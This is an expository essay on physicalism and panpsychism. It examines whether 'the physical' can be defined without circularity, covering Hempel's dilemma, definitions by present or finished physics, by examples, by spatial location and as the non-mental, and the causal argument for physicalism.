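# Physicalism versus panpsychism: can "the physical" be defined without circularity?

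## What do physicalism and panpsychism claim?

Physicalism is the thesis that everything is physical. Panpsychism is the thesis that mind, or experience in some very simple form, is a basic and widespread feature of the physical world. They are rival positions on the mind–body problem, the question of how thoughts, feelings and sensations fit into the world that physics describes. Many writers still use the older word "materialism" for physicalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001), the word "physicalism" entered philosophy only in the 1930s, through Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap of the Vienna Circle.

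Physicalism has more followers than panpsychism. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 51.9% of respondents described themselves as physicalists and 32.1% as non-physicalists, while the rest held other views (List 2023, *The first-personal argument against physicalism*). Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, dates the turning point in physicalism's favor to the 1950s and 1960s. Before then, most philosophers seem to have been dualists or idealists (idealists hold that reality is fundamentally mental). Panpsychism was most popular in the nineteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, Western philosophers largely ignored it from the 1930s until the end of the twentieth century, and a growing minority has since taken it up again.

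### Experience

Both sides accept that brains process information and steer behaviour. They disagree about experience.

Suppose a cook grabs the handle of a hot pan. Nerves fire, the hand jerks back, and next time the cook reaches for a cloth. An observer with good enough instruments could record all of this. The burn also hurts, and the hurt is an example of what philosophers call experience, or phenomenal consciousness, which means there is something it is like for the cook to be in that state. The phrase "something it is like" comes from a 1974 paper about bats by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. Bats find their way by echoes, and Nagel argued that however much we learn about a bat's brain, we cannot work out from it what it is like to be a bat.

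Mørch separates experience from functional consciousness, which covers abilities such as reasoning or registering what goes on nearby. The cook's quick withdrawal belongs with these abilities, which physicalists can explain comparatively easily. The pain is harder for them to explain. Several people can look at the same pan from different sides, and the pan would be there if nobody looked, but the pain exists only from the cook's own point of view. Everyone else has to infer it from a shout or a grimace. The subjective perspective is this first-person point of view, from which someone experiences and knows things.

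### Physicalism stated exactly

Physicalism is the view that everything is physical. Physicalists accept that the world contains pains, parliaments and prices, but they hold that such things are ultimately physical or depend completely on things that are. The philosopher David Lewis illustrated the idea with a dot-matrix picture. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, and no two pictures could differ in symmetry without differing somewhere in their dots. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. Physicalists think that pains, parliaments and prices supervene on the physical facts as the symmetry supervenes on the dots.

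An exact statement of physicalism needs the notion of a possible world, a complete way things could have been. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on physicalism, the basic formula is roughly that physicalism is true of a world if and only if every physical duplicate of that world is a duplicate of it in every respect. This is slightly too strict. A possible world could match ours particle for particle and also contain a ghost that nothing physical brought about. That world would be a physical duplicate of ours but not a duplicate in every respect, yet its mere possibility should not refute physicalism about our world. Philosophers therefore require only that any *minimal* physical duplicate of our world duplicate it in every respect. A minimal duplicate has all the physical facts of our world, whatever those facts make unavoidable, and nothing else.

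If physicalism is true, then in a particle-for-particle copy of the universe, with nothing else added, the copied cook would necessarily be in pain. If a world could have all the same physical facts without the cook's pain, physicalism is false.

The formula is best read as the minimum a physicalist must accept. List works with a supervenience thesis of this kind because practically every version of physicalism implies it, so an argument against it also counts against the stronger versions. Accepting it may not be enough to make someone a physicalist. A dualist could accept it by holding that mental facts are entirely distinct from physical facts but necessitated by them. Many philosophers have concluded that physicalism needs a closer connection than supervenience, such as identity or grounding (one fact holding in virtue of another), though they have not agreed on which.

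### The rival views

Dualism is the view that mind and matter are fundamentally different kinds of thing. Substance dualists believe that the things that think and feel are non-physical, as souls would be. Property dualists believe that people are entirely physical things but have mental properties, such as being in pain, that are wholly distinct from their physical ones.

Panpsychists agree with dualists that experience is a basic feature of reality, but they think it belongs to matter instead of existing alongside it. On the usual version of the view, a rock as a whole has no experience, but its fundamental parts, such as electrons, have experiences too simple to include hopes or worries.

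Panprotopsychists make a more cautious claim than panpsychists. They think basic things have properties that are not themselves experience but jointly give rise to it, as they do in a brain. Mørch calls these properties "protomental" and considers physicalism false in any world where they are fundamental.

### Why "physical" needs a meaning

The formula about duplicates uses the word "physical" without explaining it. List acknowledges this, calling his own version "only a definition scheme" until someone supplies a criterion for which facts or properties count as physical.

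The same formula can make physicalism true or false depending on the criterion for "physical", as two extreme criteria show. If "physical" covers every property there is, a physical duplicate of our world is automatically a duplicate in every respect, so physicalism comes out true even if our world is full of ghosts. If "physical" covers only mass, two worlds could match in every mass and differ in their electric charges, so physicalism comes out false regardless of any facts about the mind.

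Opponents of physicalism face the same problem. A dualist's claim that pain is not physical is contradictory under the first criterion and trivially true under the second. Davies (2023) argues more generally in *Let's Get 'Physical'* that dualism, panpsychism and related views are partly defined by contrast with physicalism, so any unclarity in the word "physical" affects them too. Davies adopts the philosopher Barbara Montero's modest requirement that we have at least a rough idea of the physical, and that this idea exclude something, even if only something merely possible.

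Without an agreed definition of "physical", philosophers classify panpsychism differently. Mørch treats fundamental consciousness as incompatible with physicalism and so classifies panpsychism as a non-physicalist theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on physicalism, by contrast, includes an argument that both could be true in a world whose fundamental properties are at once mental and physical. These two views of panpsychism could agree on what every particle is like, but they disagree about whether a fundamentally mental property can also count as "physical".

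### How a definition can fail

Some definitions of "physical" make physicalism false for reasons unrelated to the mind. Suppose "physical" means "material", and material things must have mass, solidity and extension in space. As Mørch notes, many particles have no mass. Photons are one example, so on this definition the existence of light would make physicalism false. Dualists would not want to refute physicalism this way, and the sensible response is to drop the definition.

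Other definitions make physicalism trivially true. Suppose "physical" means "whatever a finished physics will describe", with no limit on what that might turn out to be. Mørch considers the case in which a finished physics includes immortal souls, completely distinct from brains and as fundamental as quarks. The souls would count as physical. Physicalism would then be true in a world that Descartes, the most famous of dualists, had described more or less correctly, and a thesis that survives that much is not worth disputing. (The philosopher Carl Hempel joined falsity and triviality into a well-known dilemma about present and future physics.)

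A definition can also be circular. Suppose someone defines a physical property as one that physics describes, and then defines physics as the theories that deal with the physical realm. Both definitions may be correct, but they don't explain "physical" to anyone who lacks the concept.

Circularity can mean two things, and one of them is often harmless. A definition is circular in its wording if it repeats the word being defined, or a close relative of it. "A physical property is the sort of property that physical theory tells us about" is circular in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this matters only if the definition was meant as a reductive analysis, one that breaks the notion down into other notions. We understand plenty of words that nobody can analyse. When Thales, the early Greek philosopher, declared that everything is water, his listeners could fairly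 ask what he meant by "water", but not demand a conceptual analysis of it. In the same way, someone who can already pick out the physics books on a shelf may learn something from the definition despite the repeated word.

A definition can also be circular in a deeper way, even when its wording looks fine, if nobody can apply it without already having the concept it was supposed to supply. Davies finds this kind of circularity in the attempt to explain "physical" by examples. A parent can point to a rock or a table and tell a child that it is a physical object, and that may be enough for everyday purposes. A philosopher has to say which examples belong on the list. If people are included, then consciousness is a property of a standard physical object, and physicalism about consciousness is true by definition. If people are excluded, the person making the list has used some rule to exclude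 them, perhaps that only inanimate things we can touch and perceive together count. Anyone who follows that rule already has a working grasp of the physical before making the list.

Circularity is a problem when a definition relies on an earlier understanding that already settles the question in dispute, which here is whether experience is physical. The definition then begs the question. Relying on some earlier understanding is not a fault in itself, since every explanation does so, and Davies admits that we learn many words without non-circular definitions. Jalloh (2023), in *The nature of the physical and the meaning of physicalism*, names falsity, triviality and question-begging as the three dangers for a statement of physicalism. So the useful test for a proposed definition is whether someone undecided about the mind could apply it and get an answer without first taking a side.

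### Spät's challenge

The German philosopher Patrick Spät thinks that physicalists fail to give an acceptable definition of "the physical", and that this failure is one reason to prefer panpsychism. He set out his position in 2010, in a doctoral thesis at Freiburg and in an article, *Gradueller Panpsychismus* ("Gradual Panpsychism"). *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (Barthelmeß, Furbach and Schon, 2020) includes a short English summary of the thesis. Barthelmeß, Furbach and Schon are computer scientists who want an account of consciousness that could also apply to artificial systems. They present Spät's view because it allows for that, so their summary is sympathetic.

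Spät argues that physicalists cannot say what the physical is, because present physics is incomplete and may be wrong, and nobody can specify the complete physics of the future. He also argues that they have access to the world only through their own subjective perspective, yet leave that perspective out of their description of it. He compares them to Baron Münchhausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Spät's alternative, gradual panpsychism, holds that mental properties are present throughout physical reality and become more complex as the things that have them become physically more complex, so atoms and stones have nothing like human experience.

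Spät attacks a strong form of physicalism. *Gradueller Panpsychismus* defines it as the thesis that all events, anywhere and at any time, are physical, and that the methods of the natural sciences can therefore completely describe and explain all their properties. The duplicate formula does not include this claim about explanation. List points out that many physicalists distinguish a gap in our understanding of the world from a gap in the world itself. Such a physicalist can concede that science may never explain why the cook's burn hurts, and still insist that any exact physical copy of the cook would have to feel it.

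## Can physics tell us what is physical?

Spät objects that physicalists can point neither to present physics nor to a future one, an argument that others had made for decades. It arises because physicalists gave up defining matter for themselves. Seventeenth-century materialists required matter to be solid, inert, impenetrable and able to act only on contact. Physicists then discovered that very little in the world fits that description. According to the British philosophers Crane and Mellor (1990), in *There is No Question of Physicalism*, materialists responded by dropping their conditions and letting physics settle what there is. On this approach a physical property is one that physics describes, so physicalists must say whether they mean present physics or a future one.

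### Hempel's dilemma

Carl Hempel raised this question in 1980, in a commentary on Nelson Goodman's book *Ways of Worldmaking*. He was criticizing Neurath's view, as he read it, that every statement means the same as some statement in the language of physics. Hempel asked, "The language of what physics is meant?" Eighteenth-century physics would not do because it contained terms like "caloric fluid", a substance then identified with heat, and neither would contemporary physics, because it "will no doubt undergo further changes". Physicalists seemed to need a language for the true theory of all physical phenomena, but Hempel found it quite unclear what "physical phenomenon" meant.

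Few physicalists now defend a thesis about the meanings of statements. In 1985, however, Geoffrey Hellman turned the problem against the thesis that the world itself is physical, and Andrew Melnyk later named it "Hempel's dilemma". The philosopher Daniel Stoljar, in *Hempel's Dilemma*, reconstructs it in steps that run roughly as follows:

1. If physical properties are by definition those that current physics describes, physicalism is false.
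2. If physical properties are by definition those that an ideal, finished physics describes, we do not know what physicalism claims.
3. One of these two definitions is correct.
4. Therefore physicalism is false, or we do not know what it claims.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a physicalist who wants to avoid it has to reject one of them.

### Present physics

Current physics rests on two theories that do not fit together. General relativity treats gravity as the curvature of spacetime, and a mass in a given place curves spacetime in a definite way. Quantum theory allows a particle to be in a superposition, a state in which it has no single definite position. Together, the two theories give no settled answer to how spacetime curves around such a particle. Physicists are therefore looking for a successor theory, quantum gravity. Firt, Hemmo and Shenker (2022) point out in *Hempel's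 Dilemma* that in various approaches to quantum gravity, spacetime emerges from something more fundamental.

Suppose one of these approaches is right, and call the new basic property it introduces F. Current physics does not include F, so on the first definition F is not physical. Stoljar notes that this alone would not threaten physicalism, because physicalists accept non-physical properties, such as the beauty of Venice, as long as physical ones necessitate them. But nothing in current physics necessitates F, so physicalism would be false. A discovery about gravity would have refuted it, even if F had nothing to do with the mind.

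Stoljar thinks it unlikely that evolved creatures in a small pocket of the universe already have a complete physics, though he concedes that no evidence strictly rules this out. A physicalist could therefore still insist that present physics is complete, but the history of physics also counts against it. In 1903, two years before Einstein published special relativity, the physicist Albert Michelson wrote that the chance of anyone ever supplanting the fundamental laws was "exceedingly remote".

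*Two construals of Hempel's dilemma* (Buzaglo, 2024) distinguishes a historical argument from one about gaps in present theories. According to the historical argument, past theories of the unobservable have regularly turned out false, so present ones are probably false too, including those without gaps. The argument from gaps threatens only the parts of physics that have them. Some replies to Hempel answer only one of these arguments. Firt and colleagues conclude that the dilemma threatens dualists as well.

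### A finished physics

Stoljar imagines that scientific inquiry ends on 5 November 3027, leaving a final theory that lists the properties F, G and H. Under the second definition, physicalism is the claim that everything depends on F, G and H. We can name these properties today but have no idea what they are, just as someone can refer to "the actual inventor of the zip" without knowing who that was. We therefore cannot weigh the evidence for or against physicalism.

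Defining the physical by a finished physics can also make physicalism trivially true, with experience as well as with Mørch's immortal souls. Suppose the final theory lists mass, charge and a tiny unit of experience that every electron carries along with its charge. The unit is then physical by definition. The cook's pain consists of a vast number of these units in the right arrangement, so a physical duplicate of the cook has the same pain. The duplicate formula holds, and physicalism is true. Yet experience in this world is basic and widespread, as panpsychists believe and many physicalists deny.

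Crane and Mellor considered the proposal that a science is physical if it can in principle be reduced to physics. If "physics" here means some unspecified future physics, we cannot tell which sciences are physical until we know which ones that physics has to cover, which is what the proposal was meant to settle. Crane and Mellor called this procedure "viciously circular" and concluded that there was no question of physicalism for philosophers to debate.

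Crane later softened the conclusion in *Reply to Pettit* (1993), a response to Philip Pettit's definition of physicalism as the view that microphysical entities make up everything and microphysical laws govern everything. Crane admitted that he and Mellor had "exaggerated", since there is at least the question whether immaterial minds, which consist of nothing smaller, exist. But he thought the dilemma still applied to the mental properties that property dualists believe in. If a complete physics includes those properties, they are trivially physical. If it does not, either they don't exist or there is more to the world than physics covers. Crane's concession therefore gives content to the dispute between physicalists and believers in souls, but it doesn't help with the dispute between physicalists and panpsychists, since panpsychists don't believe in souls either.

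### Staying with present physics

Melnyk accepts the definition by present physics and argues that scientists can endorse physicalism even though, so defined, it is probably false. *From Materialism to Physicalism* treats physicalism as a scientific hypothesis. On Melnyk's view, scientists who endorse a hypothesis rank it above the rivals anyone has formulated, and they can do this while thinking it more likely false than true. Suppose someone gives physicalism a probability of 10% and no formulated rival more than 3%, leaving the rest to theories nobody has thought of. That person can endorse physicalism in the ordinary scientific sense. Melnyk argues that demanding more would hold physicalism to a higher standard than other hypotheses.

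The conflict between general relativity and quantum theory is a problem for this bet. If two theories contradict each other, the probability that both are exactly true is zero, so their conjunction can't be more probable than any rival. Melnyk can partly avoid this problem, because he ties physicalism to the entities that physicists posit and allows "some modest extension" of present physics. But then someone has to say which extensions are modest. Adding a unit of experience that left every measurement unchanged would be a very small extension, yet it is the one physicalists most want to exclude.

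Melnyk's proposal does give physicalists and panpsychists something definite to disagree about. No current physics textbook lists a unit of experience, so a panpsychist who accepts current physics and adds experience to it contradicts a physicalist who adds nothing. Past physical theories have often turned out to be false, but this doesn't favor either side, because both rely on the same physics.

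Other philosophers commit themselves to less. J. J. C. Smart argued in 1978 that neurons are ordinary matter, so we will learn nothing important about the mind from any revolution in physics. Bokulich (2011), in *Hempel's Dilemma and domains of physics*, develops this reply by arguing that mental processes lie safely within the domains where present theories are well understood. Whatever theory replaces general relativity, the sodium ions that carry a nerve signal will presumably cross cell membranes as they do now.

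Firt and colleagues are not convinced, and they cite ideas linking quantum mechanics to the mind as evidence of how little anyone knows. John von Neumann's 1932 formulation of quantum mechanics has a special rule for measurement, which he justified by appeal to the mental state of the observer at the end of the chain of measurement. Some theorists have since conjectured that the mind triggers the jump from a superposition to a definite outcome, or that superpositions in the brain help to explain consciousness. These ideas do show how little anyone knows, but they don't make it probable that quantum gravity will change the science of nerves. As Buzaglo notes, the historical argument is a stronger objection to Bokulich, because it applies even to stable theories. Historical scepticism aside, Buzaglo thinks it likely that a future physics will keep electrons and magnetic fields, or close replacements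 for them.

Smart's version has a different limit. It opens with the condition "If it be granted that the physicalist is right in identifying mind and brain", which panpsychists do not grant in the sense Smart needs. They can accept everything physicists know about ions in nerves and still say that the ions, or their parts, also have experiences. So an appeal to the physics of the brain can give physicalism about the mind a clear meaning, but it cannot show that this physics covers the mind. The appeal also addresses only part of the original thesis, which was about everything.

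Vicente (2011), in *Current Physics and 'the Physical'*, reduces the commitment to a few general features of present physics. Bodies have conserved quantities, such as energy and charge, whose totals in an isolated system stay constant, and forces govern how bodies exchange them. This proposal has the advantage of matching the definition of physicalism to the reasons for believing it. The best-known argument for physicalism starts from the premise that every physical event has a physical cause, and some philosophers trace our confidence in that premise to the conservation laws. Others, including Montero, deny that these laws support it. But the proposal also seems to allow experience to count as physical. If bodies carried units of experience, exchanged them through forces and never changed the total, the units would meet Vicente's conditions as well as electric charge does.

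### Physicalism as an attitude or a programme

Alyssa Ney proposed in 2008 that physicalism is an attitude. In her view, a physicalist undertakes to believe in whatever current physics posits, and to rely on physics alone in deciding what exists. An undertaking is neither true nor false, so Hempel's dilemma cannot show that it is false or trivial. Scientists do seem to work with a background commitment of this kind. In *The Fundamentality of Physics*, Ney observes that a neuroscientist who looks for consciousness in ion channels, or a cosmologist who assumes that some physical force drives the galaxies apart, relies on a working assumption without spelling it out.

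Firt and colleagues reply that the problem returns in a new form. People who know that present physics has serious flaws have reason not to promise to believe in whatever it posits. And if physicists one day posited a unit of experience, physicalists who kept their promise would have to accept it, and would then believe what panpsychists believe. A more serious objection is that an attitude can't be contradicted as a thesis can, so a panpsychist who says that electrons have experiences isn't contradicting the physicalist's promise.

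Dahan (2019), in *There IS a Question of Physicalism*, similarly objects that most people understand physicalism as a claim about the actual world, and that turning it into something else weakens it. She makes the same objection to the related proposal that physicalism is a research programme, a long-term project that scientists judge by its progress. This proposal is an improvement because a programme, unlike an attitude, can succeed or stall. But the project is to explain the mental in terms of the physical, so researchers still need to know which explanations are physical.

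### Dahan's test

Dahan defends defining the physical as whatever a finished physics would describe. She wants to let physicists include whatever they find in that final theory, even mental particles, and still be able to describe a discovery that would refute physicalism.

Dahan sorts large-scale objects into those with mental properties, such as humans, and those without, such as tables, chairs and hurricanes. Physicalism, on her account, is the hypothesis that the laws sufficient for tables and hurricanes are also sufficient for humans. If a "complete physics" turned out to be ordinary physics plus extra laws needed only for things with minds, it would clearly be physics with a theory of psychology added, and physicalism would be false. Dahan applies the same test to living and non-living things, and to objects with and without emergent properties, so physicalism would also be false if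 living things needed extra laws. She rules out sorting by properties that are already plainly physical, such as charge. Only charged objects need the laws of electromagnetism, but nobody thinks this refutes physicalism.

Physicalism passes the test if mental particles help to explain billiard balls as well as brains. Dahan accepts this result as "a bullet that we might have to bite", and she grants that a panpsychist would also have been right in such a world. Her test gives physicalism real content by distinguishing it from the view that minds have special laws, and to that extent she has answered Crane and Mellor. But it doesn't distinguish physicalism from panpsychism. It may not even apply to Spät's gradual panpsychism, because the group of objects without any mental properties would be empty.

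Dahan concedes in a note that her formulation is also compatible with epiphenomenalism, the view that experiences exist but have no effects. Physicists would need no extra laws to explain how epiphenomenal creatures behave, even though the creatures' experiences would be something over and above the physical. She considers epiphenomenalism an unattractive view of the actual world, partly because it leaves unexplained how we could know about our own experiences.

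### Stoljar's objection

Stoljar thinks that Hempel's dilemma fails at premise 3, which most replies leave unchallenged, apparently because it resembles the harmless truth that physics is either current or not current. The premise actually claims that one of two particular theories, current physics or a true final physics, defines the physical. Stoljar's counterexample is impetus. The medieval philosopher Jean Buridan held that someone who throws a stone gives it impetus, a power that keeps the stone moving until air resistance and gravity use it up. Nothing has impetus, and it does not appear in current physics and would not appear in a true final physics. Yet impetus is surely a physical property, even though Buridan was wrong that stones have it. Both definitions therefore fail, so the dilemma is unsound.

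The same difficulty faces every definition that relies on a particular theory, because there could always be another physical theory that posits different properties. Stoljar considers several repairs. One counts as physical any property in any physical theory that someone formulates at some time. But if the Neanderthals had outlasted us and never developed science, no one would have formulated a theory of mass, and mass would still have been a physical property. Another repair counts properties sufficiently similar to those in current physics. Its defenders would have to say in what respect impetus resembles spin and charge, which they have not done.

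A supporter of Hempel can object that physicalism concerns our world, in which there is no impetus, so it might be enough to classify the properties that things actually have. This is a fair reply to the example, but it gives up on saying what being physical is, which was Stoljar's question. Melnyk can reply more simply that he is not analysing the concept. He wants a hypothesis that is interesting and not obviously true or false, and he doubts that all physical entities share any deep feature.

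Stoljar concludes that a definition by theory has to appeal to physical theories as a kind, which includes Buridan's theory as well as Newton's and Einstein's. The natural answer to what makes a theory physical is that its subject matter is physical, but this makes the definition circular again, because "physical" and "physics" are then defined in terms of each other. Stoljar regards this as a different problem from Hempel's and leaves it unsolved.

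### Which theories count as physics?

Davies presses the same problem with two examples. Aristotle's *Physics* is, at least by title, a work of physics. It covers motion, place and time, but it also explains natural processes by the ends they serve. In the process theory of Alfred North Whitehead, the English mathematician and philosopher, the basic constituents of the world are momentary events that include an element of experience and purpose. Physicalists will not want either theory to determine what counts as physical, so they need a way to exclude both without using the concept they are trying to define.

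Physicalists might define physics by example, as the theories that resemble Newton's and Einstein's. But Aristotle's theory resembles Newton's in some respects, such as its concern with why things move, and differs in others, such as its appeal to purposes. To exclude Aristotle's theory, physicalists have to decide that its appeal to purposes matters more than the shared subject. The philosopher Chris Daly argued in 1998 that there is no way to choose the relevant resemblances without begging the question.

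One might instead define physics as what people study in physics departments. Melnyk comes close to this when he identifies physics as the successful branch of science that universities routinely teach. Davies dismisses such a criterion as "hapless nominalism", since it relies on a label. Janice Dowell had already raised the problem for a finished physics, asking "who knows what future people we'll call 'physicists' will study?" By this criterion, Whitehead's theory would count as physics if a future physics department taught it.

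Jeffrey Poland and Dowell both look for hallmarks, features that identify a theory as physical regardless of what it describes. In Dowell's version, physics is the complete and ideal scientific theory of the world's most fundamental elements, where scientific theories are those that researchers can test and confirm by the best available methods. This definition does not contain the word "physical". It would exclude an untestable doctrine of souls, but not a well-confirmed theory on which the fundamental elements have purposes or experiences. Davies accepts that one might deny Aristotle and Whitehead were doing science, but points out that someone could still produce a scientific theory that includes purposes or experiences.

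Readers of Dowell disagree about how she would treat a final physics that included basic consciousness. Davies thinks she has tacitly limited "fundamental" to physical things, since she never considers that elements of consciousness might be fundamental. This would make her definition circular. Dahan reads her as accepting that physicalism could still be true, which avoids the circularity but allows physicalism to be true in the kind of world panpsychists describe. Descartes and Leibniz might also count as physicalists if scientists had confirmed their views.

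This circularity hardly begs the question about experience if we define the physical by present physics. Someone undecided about the mind can pick out the current textbooks, check that they list no units of experience, and understand what a physicalist like Melnyk is betting on. If we define the physical by a finished physics, that person would have to decide whether a theory that listed such units was still physics, which is almost exactly what physicalists and panpsychists disagree about.

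The history of physics does not clearly settle whether a theory with basic units of experience would count as physics. When nineteenth-century physicists could not reduce electromagnetism to mechanics, they accepted electric charge and electromagnetic fields as fundamental, and everyone still called the subject physics. Firt and colleagues report Poland's conjecture that physics will come to include the mental in a similar way. Physicalists who would not call such a theory physics have to explain why experience differs from charge, and many of them simply add the condition that nothing physical is fundamentally mental.

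## Can the physical be defined by examples, by space or as the non-mental?

Philosophers, not physicists, add the condition that nothing physical is fundamentally mental, and some think it can define the physical without help from physics. Others define the physical by examples such as rocks and tables, or by location in space. These definitions rely on things people understood long before anyone taught physics, so gaps in present theories need not undermine them.

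### Rocks and tables

According to the definition by examples, a property is physical if and only if it is the sort of property that paradigmatic physical objects and their constituents have. Paradigmatic objects are clear cases, such as rocks, tables and chairs. Their constituents include electrons and quarks, so the properties of these particles also count as physical.

Davies argues that defining the physical by examples is circular, because nobody can keep people and animals off the list without already having a working grasp of the physical. This objection is weaker than it may seem. Anyone can follow the rule "only inanimate things that several people can touch and perceive", whatever they think about the mind. Keeping people off the list also doesn't imply that they have non-physical properties, since all their properties might be of the sort that rocks have. The rule relies on an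 earlier understanding, but not one that settles whether experience is physical.

A definition by examples runs into more trouble because it depends on what the examples turn out to be like. Davies, drawing on Dowell, points out that if a rock turned out to have feelings or miraculous powers, these would be physical by definition. Most panpsychists attribute experiences only to the constituents of rocks, but the definition covers constituents too, so experience would be physical if panpsychism were true. The definition can also exclude too much. If dark matter, which astronomers infer from its gravitational pull, has a property that nothing in a rock or a table shares, that property is not physical, and physicalism is false by definition.

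A defender might say that the new property only has to resemble the properties of rocks and tables. Wittgenstein observed that members of a family can resemble one another without all sharing any one feature, and perhaps physical properties are related in this way. Daly's objection to appeals to resemblance applies here too, because a physical property might lack the right resemblances to other physical properties, while a non-physical one might have them. A headache, for example, has a strength that rises and falls, as a magnetic field does. To discount this resemblance, we would already need to know which resemblances make something physical. Spurrett (2001), in *What Physical Properties Are*, defends several definitions of the physical against Daly but concedes this point.

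Another response is to let scientists discover what the examples have in common, instead of deciding it in advance as the early materialists did. The philosopher Paul Snowdon does this by treating "physical" like "water". People used "water" for the clear liquid in rivers long before chemists found that it was H2O, but the word referred to H2O all along. Similarly, "physical" might refer to whatever basic nature tables, chairs and stones share, even if nobody yet knows what it is.

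Snowdon's proposal deals well with dark matter, which is physical if it shares that basic nature, but less well with panpsychism. Snowdon counts as dualists those who think that mental phenomena are themselves among the fundamental features of the world. Panpsychists think this, but they also think that these features belong to the basic nature of stones, which makes the features physical on Snowdon's definition. The proposal therefore seems to classify panpsychists as both dualists and physicalists.

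The examples could also be events. In 1993 David Papineau began with effects that everyone takes to be physical, such as stones falling and the matter in our arms moving, and defined physics as whatever categories we need to explain them. Daly called this circular, because we must already know which effects to put on the list. Spurrett replies that we may start from cases that everyone accepts and identify further properties by their role in explaining them. Daly himself needed such cases to state his problem, and used a mass of five kilograms and a magnetic field as examples of physical properties.

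This is the best reply to the charge of circularity, but it leaves open whether the mind is physical. If an immaterial soul moved our arms, we would need souls to explain a physical effect, so souls would belong to "physics". Papineau therefore added the hypothesis that explanations of physical effects never need psychological categories. Spurrett stresses that this has to be an empirical claim. If physics includes by definition everything that moves our arms, we cannot also exclude minds from it by definition.

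### Location in space

Markosian (2000) defines a physical object as an object with a spatial location in *What Are Physical Objects?*. He finds the same idea in Thomas Hobbes, for whom a body coincides with some part of space. Souls, if there are any, exist in time but not in space, so they are not physical. If a living person consists of a body and a soul, the person is partly physical and partly not. The definition requires a location but no size, so quarks count as physical even if they are points.

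Unlike definitions that rely on particular physical theories, the spatial definition works for worlds very unlike ours. Markosian imagines a world of point-sized objects that each exist for only an instant. The laws there don't mention mass or surfaces, only unfamiliar quantities that he calls "shootspa" and "poxie". If our physicists could visit and work out those laws, they would surely be doing physics, so the objects should count as physical. The spatial definition counts them as physical because they have locations. The everyday idea that a physical object has a surface and a mass and is made of some stuff would exclude them.

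The circularity charge concerns the word "space". A red patch can lie in the lower right of someone's visual field, and colours have positions in a "colour space" that artists and printers use. Davies observes that Markosian must mean physical space, which seems to presuppose the concept he is defining. One might answer that we understand these other spaces only by analogy with ordinary space, but Davies thinks we understand ordinary space through things we can approach, leave and move around, and these are physical objects. Daly's version of the argument applies to any definition by space. Such a definition is circular if space is a system of relations between physical objects, and also if space is itself a physical object.

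Spurrett denies that either option must be circular. The relations might depend on some other set of properties, or we might be able to independently describe the object that contains all the others. He doesn't say how, so his reply shows only that the circularity may be avoidable. A more modest reply is that the circularity doesn't affect the question about the mind. Someone can learn that a stone is nearer than a tree without deciding whether stones, trees or people have anything non-physical about them.

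Defining the physical by location in space may also fail if spacetime emerges from something deeper, as it may in a theory of quantum gravity, because that deeper thing presumably has no location. Markosian holds that if the true physical theory posited objects without locations that interact with our bodies, materialism would be false, and he expects that most materialists "would throw in the towel". Davies thinks that if space emerged from something deeper, physicists would have discovered a new physical property. Davies seems to be right, since a discovery about the origin of space would not support belief in souls. Markosian's view would also conflict with his own principle that every part of a physical object is physical, if the things from which space emerges are parts of rocks.

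Minds with locations pose a different problem for Markosian's definition. John Locke seems to have thought that an immaterial mind can be somewhere, and the definition counts such a mind as a physical object. Markosian calls this a serious objection and offers two replies. We can say that minds have no location but interact directly with one body, which ties them to a place. Or we can accept that they are physical objects without mass or surfaces. He admits that his definition is partly a recommendation, because he doubts that philosophers all use "physical object" for the same concept.

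The recommendation doesn't help settle the dispute with panpsychists. An electron has a location (or, on some readings of quantum mechanics, an indeterminate one, which Markosian accepts as enough) whether or not it has experiences. Markosian defines physical objects, not physical properties, so his materialism, the thesis that all concrete objects are physical, is compatible with every particle having experiences.

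### The non-mental and the causal argument

Physicalists can exclude panpsychism directly by defining the physical as the non-mental, a strategy called the *via negativa* ("negative way"). If "non-mental" meant "not mental in any sense", the claim that pain is physical would be a contradiction. Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, therefore take it to mean "not *sui generis* mental", that is, not mental in a basic way, where "basic" means not made up of anything else. A traffic jam, by comparison, is real but not basic, because it consists of cars that are not themselves jams.

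This thin notion is enough to restate the best-known argument for physicalism, the causal argument. In its usual form it runs roughly as follows:

1. Earlier physical conditions and laws determine every physical event, so far as anything determines it.
2. Mental events have physical effects. The cook's pain, for instance, makes the cook reach for a cloth.
3. These effects do not regularly have two separate causes, each sufficient on its own.
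4. Therefore the mental events that have physical effects are themselves physical.

Philosophers call the first premise the causal closure, or completeness, of physics. Papineau, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, suggests stating it so that earlier physical events need only fix the chance of each later one. He also thinks physicalism became dominant only in the middle of the twentieth century because closure was not generally accepted until fairly recently.

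Hempel's dilemma applies to the first premise, because we have to say which physics is complete. In 1999 Spurrett and Papineau proposed replacing "physical" with "non-mental" throughout the argument, which removes the need to say what physics is. The premise then becomes that earlier non-mental conditions determine every non-mental event, so far as anything does. The movement of the cook's arm is a non-mental event, so whatever regularly causes it, including the pain, is not fundamentally mental.

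As evidence, Spurrett and Papineau cite nineteenth- and twentieth-century physiology. If special mental forces operated inside living bodies, physiologists should have noticed their effects, but after long investigation they have found only familiar forces. Carl Gillett and Gene Witmer replied in 2001 that the same dilemma applies to the word "physiological". If it means what present physiology describes, it is false that physiological conditions determine our movements. If it means what a future physiology will describe, that physiology might include mental causes.

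Montero and Papineau answer that their argument needs no such claim about physiology. Physiologists have not yet found all the causes of bodily movement, but they have found no fundamentally mental ones, and Montero and Papineau infer that there probably are none. They acknowledge that a failed search is sometimes poor evidence, as when I see no bats in my cellar but visit it only by day. But they add that no other kind of investigation has found such causes either. Our own experience may reveal that pains make us act, but it doesn't reveal that pains are fundamentally mental.

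The answer works against Gillett and Witmer, but the cellar example is more damaging than Montero and Papineau allow. *The Via Negativa* (2010) contains the objection that this kind of inductive support begs the question in favour of physicalism. Whether it does so depends on who the opponent is. The neuroscientist John Eccles believed that an immaterial mind acts on the brain. If he were right, particles in the brain might sometimes accelerate for no discoverable physical reason, and physiologists could in principle detect this. Panpsychists don't have to predict such accelerations, since they can accept everything physicists know about the matter in nerves. So physiologists' failure to detect basic experience is no evidence that it doesn't exist.

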